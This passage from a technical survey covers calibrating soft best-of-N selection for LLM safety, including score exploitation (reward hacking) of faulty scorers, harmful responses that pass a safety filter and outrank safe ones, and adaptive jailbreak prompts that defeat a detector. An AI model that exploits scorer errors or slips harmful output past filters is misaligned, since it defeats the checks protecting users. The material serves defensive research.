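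The developer can also keep every undominated setting, meaning one for which no other setting is at least as good on both rates and better on at least one. Eight of the 12 settings qualify. The setting beta = 8 and gamma = 2 doesn't, because beta = 4 and gamma = 1 has lower rates of both kinds. Someone still has to choose among the eight, but they can see how much the other rate rises with each reduction in attack success. It is also fairest to compare two defences using their full sets, since a comparison at one setting each may only reflect their developers' different preferences about the trade-off.

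A weighted sum can miss some of these eight settings. With a ceiling of 10%, the best choice is beta = 4 and gamma = 2, with rates of 9% and 10%, but no pair of weights would select it. Using beta = 2 and gamma = 1 for a random 60% of requests, and beta = 4 and gamma = 1 for the rest, would give rates of 9% and 9.4%. Any weighted sum therefore favours at least one of those two settings over beta = 4 and gamma = 2.

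### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues built their algorithm, HedgeTune, to find the point of zero covariance described in the previous section, where more sharpening stops improving true quality. For soft best-of-N with a fixed N, they describe a numerical search that works as follows:

1. Collect responses that have two ratings each, one from the scorer and one from a trusted source, such as a stronger model that costs too much to run on every request.
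2. Convert the scorer's ratings to percentiles, so that 0.9 means a response outscored 90% of the others.
3. For a trial value of beta, draw many random sets of N percentiles, and weight the members of each set by exp(beta × percentile).
4. Calculate the covariance between trusted rating and percentile within each set, and average the results. This average estimates how fast true quality is changing at that beta.
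5. Raise beta if the average is positive and lower it if the average is negative, until it is close to zero.

Bisection, one standard method for the last step, repeatedly halves the search range. Ten halvings of a range from 0 to 20 narrow the answer to within 0.02.

Their mathematical example illustrates what the algorithm searches for. True quality follows x¹²(1 − x), rescaled to peak at 1, where x is the percentile. Quality rises until about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the 100th. With an unlimited number of candidates, average true quality is 0.19 at beta = 0 and peaks at about 0.67 near beta = 13.5. At higher values of beta, it falls towards zero even though the average score keeps rising.

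HedgeTune is less dependable for soft best-of-N than this example suggests. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of a single turning point does not cover soft best-of-N, and that ordinary estimates became numerically unstable there. A point of zero covariance could be a trough in true quality or the lower of two peaks. If true quality improves all the way to ordinary best-of-N, there may be no finite turning point. A coarse grid that includes both extremes would reveal most of these problems, and HedgeTune could then refine the answer within a promising interval.

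The algorithm also needs a single number for true quality. To use it on refusals, a developer would have to combine harmful responses and needless refusals into one rating, which amounts to choosing a weighted sum. A developer who instead sets a ceiling on attack success needs a different search, one that finds the beta at which attack success equals the ceiling.

### Gradient calibration

Wang and colleagues' method can tune several settings together, including alpha and a separate inverse temperature for each scorer. It also begins with stored candidates. For each calibration prompt, the developer samples responses from the model, then records each response's scores and log-probability and obtains a trusted rating of it. In their mathematics experiment, the rating is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

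All settings start at 1. The algorithm computes the candidates' weights and then the objective, which for one scorer is

average trusted rating under the weights − penalty × (alpha² + beta²)

The search calculates how a small increase in each setting would change the objective, moves every setting in the direction that improves it, and repeats. Wang and colleagues take 500 such steps with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the size of each step.

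The slope of the objective with respect to beta is the covariance between trusted rating and score within each prompt's candidates, averaged over prompts, minus 2 × penalty × beta. Without a penalty, the algorithm stops only where the average covariance is zero, as HedgeTune does. Wang and colleagues say their method is essentially HedgeTune when alpha is fixed at 1 and beta is kept from going negative.

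The penalty keeps beta finite when raising it would always increase the average trusted rating on the calibration data. This happens, for example, when every prompt has one safe candidate and one harmful candidate, and the scorer always rates the safe one higher by 1. A penalty of 0.01 would then stop beta at about 2.8, where the system returns the safe response 94% of the time. With a penalty of 0.00001, the value Wang and colleagues used for mathematics, beta would stop at about 8.7 and the system would return the safe response more than 99.9% of the time.

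Infinite sharpening may be right if the scorer is perfect, but 200 prompts without a mistake can't establish that. The penalty represents a preference for caution, and the developer has to choose its size. Its effect also depends on the scale of the scores, because smaller ratings require a larger beta to produce the same weights, which increases the penalty.

Khattar and colleagues, who adapted this method for their robot arm, had to run a grid search over the penalty. They compared zero with four values from 0.00001 to 0.01, again spaced logarithmically. Zero performed best under all three types of scorer error.

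Their fits also show that the best weights depend on the objective, which here was the average of true safety and true task progress. In one condition, where the scorer's estimates of position were noisy, the algorithm did best by giving the safety score zero weight and relying on task progress alone. Maximising an average does not guarantee a limit on harmful responses, so a developer who wants one should build it into the objective.

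Khattar and colleagues multiplied all the weights by 16 when they evaluated the fitted settings, so the final selection was much sharper than the one the algorithm had optimised. This makes it hard to tell whether a change in the results came from rebalancing the two scores or from sharpening. If a developer changes the overall sharpness after calibration, the calibrated values may no longer be the best.

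Collecting trusted ratings takes the most resources of any part of the method. Wang and colleagues used 200 calibration questions and up to 200 responses to each, so they needed as many as 40,000 ratings. For school mathematics, a program can compare each final answer with a reference, but there is no answer key for harmful responses. If people spent a minute on each response, 40,000 ratings would take them more than 650 hours. An automated judge is faster, but calibration will favour responses that benefit from the judge's mistakes. Wang and colleagues did not test the method on jailbreaks, which they list as future work.

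They also tried a method that uses labels but needs no search. It measures how far correct responses outscore incorrect ones on each scorer and how the scorers' errors are related, then gives more weight to scorers that are accurate and make independent mistakes. The formula multiplies the average score gaps by the inverse of their covariance matrix. Under the method's assumptions, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which response ranks first. A developer could therefore use the method to estimate the ratio of beta to gamma, but would still have to search for the overall sharpness.

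### How much the mix of prompts matters

A temperature chosen on one set of prompts may be wrong for another. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz examined this for the token sampling temperature in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026). They gave four models questions in programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and typically drew 1,500 responses per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They counted a question as solved if at least one of K attempts was correct.

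The best temperature varied from question to question, but it depended more on K, the number of attempts, than on how hard the question was. Questions that need far fewer than K attempts get solved at almost any reasonable temperature, and those that need far more hardly ever get solved, so the choice of temperature depends mainly on questions that need about K attempts.

To test how well this protects a developer, the researchers randomly changed the share of hard and easy questions, chose a temperature on the distorted mix, and evaluated it on the original one. When the KL divergence between the two mixes was between 1 and 2, 99% of the distortions reduced performance by less than 10%. When it was above 3, which is a very large mismatch, about 90% of the distortions still reduced performance by less than 10%.

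These results are encouraging but apply only partly to the weight temperature. Refusals show a similar effect, since reweighting has little influence on prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never refuses. The best beta therefore depends mostly on the prompts in between, and adding more prompts at either extreme should not change it much.

But Orly and colleagues varied the proportions of hard and easy questions that all had the same goal, whereas adversarial and harmless prompts have opposite goals. In the ten-candidate example, the best beta was about 1.6 with equal numbers of each and zero when 99% of prompts were harmless. A ceiling avoids this dependence on the mix of harmless and adversarial prompts because it treats the two rates separately, but attack success still depends on which attacks the calibration set contains and in what proportions.

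### Sampling error

A measured rate also depends on which prompts happened to be in the calibration set. If the true rate is p and there are n independent prompts, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a rate of 5% and 200 prompts, this is 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% range is roughly 2% to 8%. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 percentage points would take 1,900 prompts.

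This formula is exact when each test counts as a complete success or a complete failure. When averaging over stored weights, the error can be smaller than the formula gives but not larger, because many prompts then contribute a fraction, such as a 10% chance of a harmful response. Drawing more candidates per prompt reduces the part of the error that comes from the candidates, but doesn't make up for having too few prompts.

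In the invented grid, the choice between 13% and 21% over-refusal depended on whether attack success was 6% or 5%, a difference of two prompts out of 200 adversarial ones. If the two measurements were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 2.3 points. But both use the same prompts and candidates, so comparing them prompt by prompt is more precise. If one setting fails on ten prompts and the other fails on those ten plus two more, the standard error is 0.7 points. Even then, two prompts are too few to show that the second setting is worse.

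Setting a ceiling on attack success requires even more caution. A developer who tests 200 prompts once each can be 95% confident that attack success is below 5% only if at most four responses are harmful. That is a measured rate of 2%, which every setting in the invented grid exceeds.

Very fine grids make these limits easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues built a jailbreak detector that flags prompts when the model has low confidence in its first token. They tested temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01 and used the value that worked best on training data in all their experiments. The search has the same form as one for a reweighting temperature, although this temperature does not affect response weights.

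AUC is the chance that the detector is more confident about a random harmless prompt than about a random attack, where 0.5 is guesswork. Across three models and two attacks, temperature scaling raised the complete detector's AUC by between 0.006 and 0.050. On Vicuna, under the AutoDAN attack, AUC rose from 0.786 to 0.796, with a reported margin of error of 0.018 on the second figure. Because the whole benefit of tuning can be smaller than the margin of error, differences in AUC between temperatures 0.01 apart mean very little. A fine grid is harmless if the developer treats the result as a broad range of good values.

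Bootstrapping shows how broad that region is. The developer resamples the calibration prompts with replacement, repeats the entire search, and counts how often each setting is selected. Each prompt should be kept with all its candidates, because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. If several settings are selected about equally often, the developer should choose the one with the lowest beta because it changes the model's behaviour least.

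Using more prompts doesn't correct errors in the labels. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of harmful responses as safe and 10% of safe ones as harmful. A true attack success rate of 5% would then be measured as 14%, and every difference between settings would shrink by a fifth. The settings would still rank in the same order if the judge's error rates were the same for all of them, but none could meet a 5% ceiling on the measured rate. A developer can estimate both error rates on a sample of human-labelled responses and adjust for them.

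### Tuning and testing on the same prompts

The setting with the lowest measured attack success rate on the calibration prompts probably has a higher true rate, because its measurement was low partly by chance. If ten settings all have a true rate of 5% and a developer measures each on a separate set of 200 prompts, the lowest measurement will be about 2.6% on average. When all the settings share the same prompts and candidates, their errors are similar, so this bias is smaller but not zero. Measuring the chosen setting on a separate test set, which HarmBench requires, removes the bias.

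For two of their three types of scorer error, Khattar and colleagues fitted the weights on three robot tasks and tested them on the other 57. For the third type, they acknowledge fitting and testing on the same 60 tasks, so those results are weaker evidence of how the weights would perform on new tasks.

When they used cross-validation to choose the penalty, fitting on some tasks and checking on others, they kept all the decisions from each task in the same group. Similarly, all versions of an adversarial prompt should go on the same side of the split between calibration and test sets. If the calibration set contains one wording of a request for malware and the test set contains another, the test is only partly new.

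If the calibration and test sets contain different requests but both use the GCG attack, a good test result shows only that the temperature works on new requests under a familiar attack. To learn whether it works against unfamiliar attacks, the developer has to leave whole attack methods out of calibration.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a second version of their detector, which adds a learned instruction to each prompt. They trained it on GCG and AutoDAN attacks. On Vicuna, it raised AUC from 0.80 to almost 1.00 against AutoDAN, but only from 0.86 to 0.93 against Cipher, which hides the request in a code and was not used in training. AUC also rose more against AutoDAN than against Cipher on the other two models.

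Testing on held-out known attacks still doesn't show how a defence performs against an attacker who studies it. Chen and colleagues optimised prompts against their original detector on Vicuna, with full access to both the detector and the model. The detector's AUC fell to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. When they optimised the prompts on a different model and transferred them to Vicuna, the AUC was about 0.9.

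## Experiments in which the scorer makes mistakes

To study how a scorer's errors affect the best temperature, researchers need to know both the scorer's ratings and the true quality of the responses. Some build a scorer with a chosen amount of error, and others compare an existing scorer with a more trusted judge.

These experiments test for score exploitation, also called reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues define it for any selection method with one adjustable strength, such as beta or N. It occurs when, beyond some threshold, the true quality of the returned responses falls while their average score and their distance from the original model keep rising.

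### A scorer of chosen accuracy

Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that reads images and text, answer multiple-choice science questions from ScienceQA with a single letter. Each question had only two to five options, so they could calculate the distribution p^alpha × exp(beta × score) exactly, without sampling candidates. Their artificial scorer rewarded the correct option at a rate they set, and a wrong option the rest of the time. They calibrated alpha and beta on 200 questions and tested them on another 4,041.

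Without the scorer, LLaVA got 63.4% of the questions right when it sampled its letter from its own probabilities, and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely letter. A system that follows only the scorer is exactly as accurate as the scorer, whether that is 95% or 20%. The calibrated combination generally did better than either the model or the scorer alone.

The best alpha and beta depended on the scorer's accuracy. When the scorer was nearly always right, the best alpha was close to zero, because the model added little. At middling accuracies the best alpha was larger, so the system relied more on the model. The best beta was positive for accurate scorers and negative for those below about 40% accuracy.

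Forty per cent is roughly the accuracy of random guessing on ScienceQA. The covariance result explains why the sign changes there. Suppose a question has K options, the model gives the correct one probability q, and the scorer favours the correct one with probability a and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. At alpha = 1 and beta = 0, the average covariance between being correct and being favoured is

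q(1 − q) × (a − (1 − a)/(K − 1))

This is zero when a = 1/K, the accuracy of random guessing. When a is lower, the scorer's choice of an option is evidence against that option. For example, if there are four options and the scorer is right 10% of the time, it favours each wrong option 30% of the time on average, so the option it favours is the least likely to be right. A negative beta lowers that option's weight. When Wang and colleagues ruled out negative values, the best beta for such scorers was zero, so the system used the model alone. Two other models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, gave similar results.

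With a safety scorer, a negative beta would favour the responses rated most dangerous. That could help only if the ratings were worse than chance on most prompts the system receives, and a developer who knew this would do better to replace the scorer.

The team's other test used four small language models to score candidate answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model's score was the average log-probability it gave to the candidate's tokens. After calibration, the combined scores raised accuracy on 1,119 new problems from 43.7% to 60.1% when Gemma-3-1B generated the candidates. When the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini, generated them, accuracy rose only from 81.5% to 83.9%.

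Always returning the top candidate under the calibrated weights did slightly better still for all four models, reaching 62.8% with Gemma's candidates, so softer selection had no advantage once the team had combined the scores well. The formula that sets the weights without a search came within about three points of these results for three of the models. For Gemma, it reached only 43.4%, no better than using no scorer.

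Neither task tests refusal. The questions are harmless and have correct answers, so a refusal would count as a wrong answer. The results show how the best beta depends on a scorer's accuracy, but they don't show how accurate a safety scorer is or how its errors affect responses to harmful requests.

### Why errors can produce a best temperature

Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study the same dependence in a mathematical model that they can solve. Each candidate is a number drawn from a bell curve around the model's average prediction, m, with variance v. The scorer has its own target and rates candidates by their squared distance from it, with closer ones scoring higher. Starting from a very high temperature, lowering tau reduces the average squared error if

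v + 2 × (m − truth) × (m − target) > 0

Suppose the model predicts 10 on average, with a variance of 1, and the truth is 12. A scorer with a target of 15 gives a value of 21, so sharpening helps. A scorer with a target of 9 is also wrong by 3, but it gives −3, so sharpening hurts. A perfect scorer gives 9, so sharpening at first helps less than it does with the target of 15, because the higher target partly corrects the model's low predictions.

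Halder and Pehlevan show that, for a fixed number of candidates, there can be a best temperature, and that it is lower for better scorers. With a poor scorer, drawing more candidates eventually increases the error. At a low temperature, this also happens with scorers that are good enough to avoid it at a higher temperature. They also observed a best temperature and a best number of candidates when language models answered GSM8K problems and other models scored the answers.

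A scorer's average error is a poor guide to how sharply a system should follow it. Aminian and colleagues use a measure of error that changes with beta:

(1/beta) × log(average of exp(beta × squared error))

This measure becomes the ordinary average squared error as beta approaches zero, and it approaches the largest squared error on any response the model could write as beta grows. Suppose a scorer is exactly right on 999 responses in 1,000 and off by 3 on the remaining one. The measure is 0.009 near beta = 0, 2.2 at beta = 1 and 5.5 at beta = 2, and it approaches 9 as beta grows further. Rare mistakes that barely change an accuracy figure can therefore dominate a sharply weighted system. Aminian and colleagues find, in theory and in experiments, that softer selection reduces score exploitation, especially when the scorer is poor.

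### A robot arm with faulty predictions

In their robot-arm experiments, Khattar and colleagues chose which errors the scorer made. A simulator predicted the result of each of 75 candidate movements, and the score weighted safety and progress on the task equally. The team introduced one of three errors into these predictions: random noise of about 10 centimetres in the positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly to commands, or an arm that responded too strongly. They then ran the chosen movements in a simulation without the error, so the errors affected only the scores.

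The team ran 60 tasks ten times each. Safe completion means finishing the task without breaking any safety constraint, such as avoiding contact with a simulated human hand. The violation rate is the share of attempts that broke at least one constraint. The team tried four values of beta, and the table shows the one they highlight for each type of error. Without selection, safe completion was 43.8% and the violation rate was 10.3%.

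| Error in the predictions | Ordinary best-of-N: safe completion / violations | Soft best-of-N: safe completion / violations | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 44.5% / 9.8% | 45.8% / 8.2% | 2 |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% / 7.8% | 53.0% / 5.2% | 16 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% / 9.5% | 52.2% / 7.2% | 8 |
| None | 49.8% / 4.5% | not reported | – |

For the two arm errors, a moderate beta performed better than always taking the top score, while beta = 0.5 lost most of the gain over no selection. With noisy positions, beta made little difference. At beta = 16, safe completion was 45.5% and the violation rate was 8.5%, almost the same as at beta = 2. No single beta was best on both measures under every type of error.

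These differences are modest. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference between two completion rates would be about 2.9 points, so a gain of 4.3 points could be due to chance. The team also chose the best of four settings using the same attempts they used to report its results, which favours soft selection. However, both arm errors produced gains of similar size, and both measures improved.

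Errors in the scorer reduced the safety benefit of selection more than its benefit for completing tasks. With a perfect scorer, ordinary best-of-N with 75 candidates raised safe completion by 6.0 points and cut violations by 5.8. With a faulty scorer, it achieved about half of the gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the reduction in violations, averaged over the three types of error.

One task, placing a frying pan, shows score exploitation clearly. With noisy positions, raising N from 5 to 75 increased the average predicted score of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196, but their score without the noise fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot completed the task safely in one attempt out of ten at N = 5 and in none at N = 75, compared with 100% of attempts when the scorer was perfect. Khattar and colleagues chose their most striking examples after seeing the results, so the averages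 over all 60 tasks better indicate how common the problem is.

To find out how unsafe movements got through, the team replayed stored decisions from 40 of the tasks and considered only movements that the scorer predicted to be safe. With noisy positions, the number of decisions that led to a violation rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this rise may come from 268 decisions that the five-candidate count left out because the scorer predicted none of the five to be safe. But the arm errors produced the same pattern even though no decisions were excluded. As N grew, the number of unsafe movements that the scorer had predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one.

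A rule that uses only the scorer's predictions can't remove these movements, because the scorer predicts that they are safe. A higher temperature can make the system less likely to choose them, but it also gives more weight to movements that the scorer correctly rated as poor.

Recalibrating the balance between safety and progress gave mixed results compared with equal weights at beta = 16. For the strong arm, it slightly increased safe completion and slightly reduced violations on tasks not used for calibration. For the weak arm, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%, and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. With noisy positions, where calibration had given the safety score zero weight, safe completion and violations both increased.

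### Harmful responses that pass a safety filter

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies language models, which, unlike the robot, must sometimes refuse requests. In their system, a model writes N responses, a safety filter removes those it rates as unsafe, and a second scorer ranks the rest. The system returns the top-ranked response, or nothing if none passes the filter. The paper defines safety hacking as returning an unsafe response that passed the filter.

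The filter mistakenly lets some harmful responses through, and the ranking can then make the system more likely to return them. Suppose 1% of the model's responses are harmful ones that pass the filter, and the second scorer ranks them above every safe response. The system then returns a harmful response whenever at least one of these is among its N candidates. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500.

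For their main experiment, Wachi and colleagues took 714 harmful requests from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AdvBench. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, wrote 256 responses to each. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the responses, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. The HarmBench classifier judged which responses were actually harmful. The team then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept everything else the same.

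The table separates two ways a harmful response can be returned. Either no safe candidate passes the filter, or a safe one passes but a harmful one scores higher. All rates are shares of the occasions when at least one response passed the filter, and the parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Ranking model | N | Harmful response returned | No safe candidate available | Harmful candidate outscored the safe ones |
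|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

Drawing more candidates meant that at least one was almost always safe. With Beaver, the system still became more likely to return a harmful response, because harmful responses often scored highest. With Skywork, safe responses scored highest more often, and the failure rate fell. Both cases used the same safety filter, so knowing its accuracy would not have been enough to predict whether a larger N would help.

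Beaver's results also fit the definition of score exploitation. As N grew, the average Beaver score of the returned responses rose, but their average rating from GPT-5 mini, another language model, fell. GPT-5 mini was instructed to penalise both unsafe and useless responses.

The pattern held with a different filter, ShieldGemma, though the rise was smaller. The share of returned responses that were harmful rose from 12.1% at N = 1 to 14.8% at N = 256, while the share of prompts for which nothing passed the filter fell from 14.2% to 1.3%. Counting all prompts, including those with no returned response, the harmful share rose from about 10.4% to 14.6%. The published rates therefore understate how much more often a user would receive a harmful response.

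The paper's remedy resembles soft best-of-N. It subtracts a cutoff from each score and weights each candidate in proportion to the remainder, giving zero weight to any candidate that scores below the cutoff. An adjustable setting determines the cutoff and, like tau, spreads the weight more evenly as it increases. With four candidates scoring 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a setting of 1, the weights are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. Soft best-of-N at tau = 1 would give 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%.

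The two rules differ more when scores vary widely. If scores can range over 4 points and the setting is 1, the remedy gives a candidate at most five times an equal share, while soft best-of-N at tau = 1 gives at most exp(4), or about 55, times an equal share. Wachi and colleagues also clip extreme scores, because otherwise one very high score could still receive all the weight.

In a small simulation, 39% of responses were safe and passed the filter, 1% were harmful and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The ranking scores had much larger random errors for the harmful responses. With 8,192 candidates, ordinary best-of-N returned a harmful response 99.96% of the time. The remedy reduced this to 15.2% with its setting at 0.02, 4.2% at 0.1 and 1.5% at 1. A random choice among the responses that passed would be harmful about 2.5% of the time.

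On the real requests, the remedy helped only when the ranking was bad. With Beaver, it kept the failure rate closer to that of a random choice among the responses that passed. With Skywork, the ranking was helping and softening the selection weakened it, so with 256 candidates the remedy returned harmful responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N.

Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit that covers any way of reweighting the responses that pass the filter, including soft best-of-N, which they did not test. If m responses pass and a share h of them are harmful, reweighting can raise the chance of returning a harmful one by at most

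square root of ((m/ESS − 1) × h × (1 − h))

where ESS is the effective sample size. This limit is loose. With h at 9.1% and an effective sample size of half of m, it allows harmful responses up to 38% of the time. Even when the effective sample size is 90% of m, it allows 19%. And if the weights are all equal, the system still returns harmful responses at the 9.1% rate.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a safety defence, but it covers only half of the trade-off. All the prompts were harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often the system would refuse harmless ones. The figures also depend on the HarmBench classifier, which the paper does not treat as ground truth.

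### Errors that an attacker chooses

Synthetic errors are random, or at least do not depend on who is asking. In the ScienceQA experiment, the scorer was equally likely to be wrong on every question, so its average accuracy applied to each of them. Average accuracy does not describe how a safety scorer performs against an attacker, who looks for the prompts it gets wrong and sends only those.

Suppose every prompt produces one safe and one harmful candidate, and the scorer rates one of them 1 point higher than the other. On 90% of prompts, it rates the safe candidate higher 95% of the time. The other 10% use wordings that make it less accurate, and there it rates the safe candidate higher only 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 88.5%.

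At beta = 3, a scorer with that accuracy on every prompt would let the system return a harmful response 15% of the time. An attacker who has found the confusing wordings gets one 68% of the time. At beta = 0, the attacker would get one 50% of the time, so raising beta protects the system against ordinary requests but weakens it against this attack. No single beta is best for both, because the system is safer with a positive beta on ordinary requests and a negative beta on the confusing ones.

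Some methods depend on a scorer's errors being less harmful than they could be. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a more pessimistic form of best-of-N, which is meant to exploit the possibility that real scorers don't err in the worst possible way. This assumption is reasonable when ordinary users write the prompts, but attackers try to make it false.

The simulation by Wachi and colleagues suggests how much an attacker could gain. It used 8,192 candidates and varied the spread of the scoring errors on harmful responses. When the spread was 0.2, the same as for safe responses, ordinary best-of-N never returned a harmful response. At 0.6, it returned one 70% of the time, although the filter made no more mistakes than before. An adversarial prompt that produces a few harmful responses with very high scores would have a similar effect.

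Experiments with controlled errors can therefore show which features of a scorer make a low temperature dangerous, but how dangerous it is depends on what attackers can find. To estimate the danger, a developer has to generate candidates from adversarial prompts and check how often the highest-scoring harmful response outscores the highest-scoring safe one. In the ShieldGemma test with 256 candidates, this happened in 35% of the cases where at least one harmful and one safe response passed the filter. The team reports no attempt to reword the requests to mislead the scorer.

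## Experiments that measure safety and helpfulness together

Wachi and colleagues tested only harmful requests. To choose a weight temperature, tau, a developer would want to measure both attack success on adversarial prompts and over-refusal on harmless ones at every value of tau. No published experiment appears to report both.

Some studies come close to measuring how a temperature for reweighting finished responses affects both safety and helpfulness. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports attack success and over-refusal at five values of a temperature, but that temperature weights training examples. The closest experiments on finished responses use a fixed temperature or none, and search for the right balance between a safety score and a helpfulness score.

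### A budget for harm

A developer who ranks responses by helpfulness minus lambda times harmfulness has to choose lambda, and it is hard to say in advance whether 0.5 or 3 is reasonable. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method in which the developer instead sets a limit on average harm and a search finds the lambda that meets it.

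LARA uses two scorers. One gives each response a helpfulness score r, and the other gives it a cost c, which is higher for more harmful responses. The aim is to find the distribution pi that maximises

average r under pi − tau × KL(pi, p)

while keeping the average c under pi at or below a budget b. (Chittepu and colleagues write beta for the temperature and tau for the budget.) The standard way to handle such a limit is to charge a price for cost. With a price of lambda, the score becomes r − lambda × c, and the proof given earlier applies to this new score. The best distribution for a fixed lambda is therefore

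w proportional to p × exp((r − lambda × c)/tau)

Substituting w into the objective leaves a function of lambda alone:

g(lambda) = tau × average over prompts of log(average over responses of exp((r − lambda × c)/tau)) + lambda × b

The right lambda is the non-negative value that minimises g. The slope of g is the budget minus the average cost under w, so g stops falling where the average cost equals the budget. If the responses already meet the budget at lambda = 0, lambda stays at zero.

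Raising lambda lowers the average cost at a rate equal to the variance of the cost within each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by tau. A variance is never negative, so the average cost never rises as lambda increases, and a binary search can find the lambda at which it crosses the threshold. HedgeTune looks for a peak in true quality, so it has no such guarantee. LARA has one because it controls a measured score, but true harm can still rise as that score falls if the cost model misjudges some harmful responses.

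For calibration, the team took 2,000 prompts from the training part of BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and drew 20 responses to each. They resampled the prompts 10,000 times, solved for lambda each time, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting values, which errs towards safety. The whole procedure took about two minutes.

They also prove a bound on the calibration error, but it is too loose to help choose a sample size. If both scores lie between −1 and 1, lambda is at most 1 and tau is 1, then with 20 responses per prompt the bound allows an error of about 345 in the average cost, which must itself lie between −1 and 1. The bound also grows exponentially as tau falls.

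### Exchange rate and strictness

Lambda sets how much more helpful a response must be to offset one more unit of harm, and tau sets how strictly the system follows the resulting combined score.

The earlier ten-candidate example used two inverse temperatures, beta for safety and gamma for helpfulness. If cost is the negative of the safety score, gamma equals 1/tau and beta equals lambda/tau. Lowering tau therefore raises beta and gamma in proportion, while changing lambda changes their ratio. For the same two prompts, the next table gives the chance of refusing the adversarial prompt, followed by the chance of refusing the harmless one. Without reweighting, these are 20% and 10%.

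| | Tau = 1 | Tau = 0.5 | Tau = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda = 0.5 | 20% / 6% | 20% / 4% | 20% / 1% |
| Lambda = 1 | 40% / 10% | 65% / 10% | 93% / 10% |
| Lambda = 2 | 83% / 23% | 99% / 45% | nearly 100% / 86% |

At lambda = 0.5, a refusal's two-point advantage in safety on the adversarial prompt exactly offsets its one-point loss in helpfulness, so changing the temperature doesn't affect how often the system refuses it. At lambda = 2, safety is weighted so heavily that lowering tau also produces needless refusals. When lambda is between 0.5 and 1, lowering tau makes the system refuse the adversarial prompt more often and the harmless one less often. With lambda at 0.75 and tau at 0.1, it refuses the adversarial prompt 97% of the time and the harmless one about 1% of the time.

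So if the exchange rate suits every prompt and the scores are right, the best temperature is zero. Wang and colleagues derive a similar result for questions with two possible answers, when the scorers' errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose the right answer's combined score is higher by 1 point on average, and this lead has a standard deviation of 1. Always returning the higher-scoring answer is right 84% of the time, while sampling at tau = 1 is right about 70% of the time.

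Real prompts vary much more than the two in the example, and an exchange rate that suits one may be wrong for another. A temperature above zero can limit the damage from a poor exchange rate or a faulty scorer. A sweep of tau at one lambda could therefore be misleading, because the best tau might be compensating for a lambda that the researcher should have changed.

### What LARA achieved

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, after fine-tuning both to follow instructions. Their main test used ordinary best-of-N with 20 candidates, which always returns the response with the highest r − lambda × c. The calibration assumes a positive temperature, but the selection uses a temperature of zero, so the lambda found by the search may not be exactly right for best-of-20. Khattar and colleagues created a similar mismatch when they sharpened their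 fitted weights for the robot arm.

A developer could avoid the mismatch by running the same binary search directly on best-of-20, because for any fixed set of candidates, the cost of the top-ranked response also never rises as lambda rises.

The table shows the lambda found for Llama at each budget, with the average cost of the responses that best-of-20 then returned. A lower cost means a safer response.

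| Cost budget | Lambda | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | budget can't be met |

Best-of-20 met every budget for which a solution existed, usually by a margin of about 0.13. Some of that margin probably comes from the cautious percentile, and some may come from the mismatch in temperature. At a budget of −3.50, the system needed no penalty because its average cost at lambda = 0 was already −3.503, but the calibration still added a small one.

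Tightening the cost budget from −4.00 to −4.25 nearly triples lambda, and tightening it again to −4.50 multiplies lambda by ten. At a lambda of 17, the helpfulness score can hardly affect the choice unless two candidates have almost the same cost. At even tighter budgets, the model doesn't generate enough low-cost responses for any lambda to meet the budget.

The team then compared LARA with other methods on 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts, using Llama. Two public scorers from the Beaver family, separate from those used for selection, rated helpfulness and harm. At the calibrated lambda of about 0.6, best-of-20 had the best trade-off among methods that don't change the model's weights. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a model fine-tuned for safety, and about as harmless. With lambda at zero, its responses were much more harmful. With lambda at 2, they were less helpful and only slightly safer.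 Safe-RLHF, which fine-tunes the model under a limit on measured harm, did better than all of these methods.

LARA can also supply the score for methods that steer the model while it writes. These methods score each possible next token by

log-probability of the token + weight × score of the text so far

The weight acts as an inverse temperature at every token. The team kept it at 2 and considered the 50 most likely tokens at each step. LARA's link to the cost budget is no longer exact here, because the correct weight for a token depends on every response that could follow from it, and there are too many to sum.

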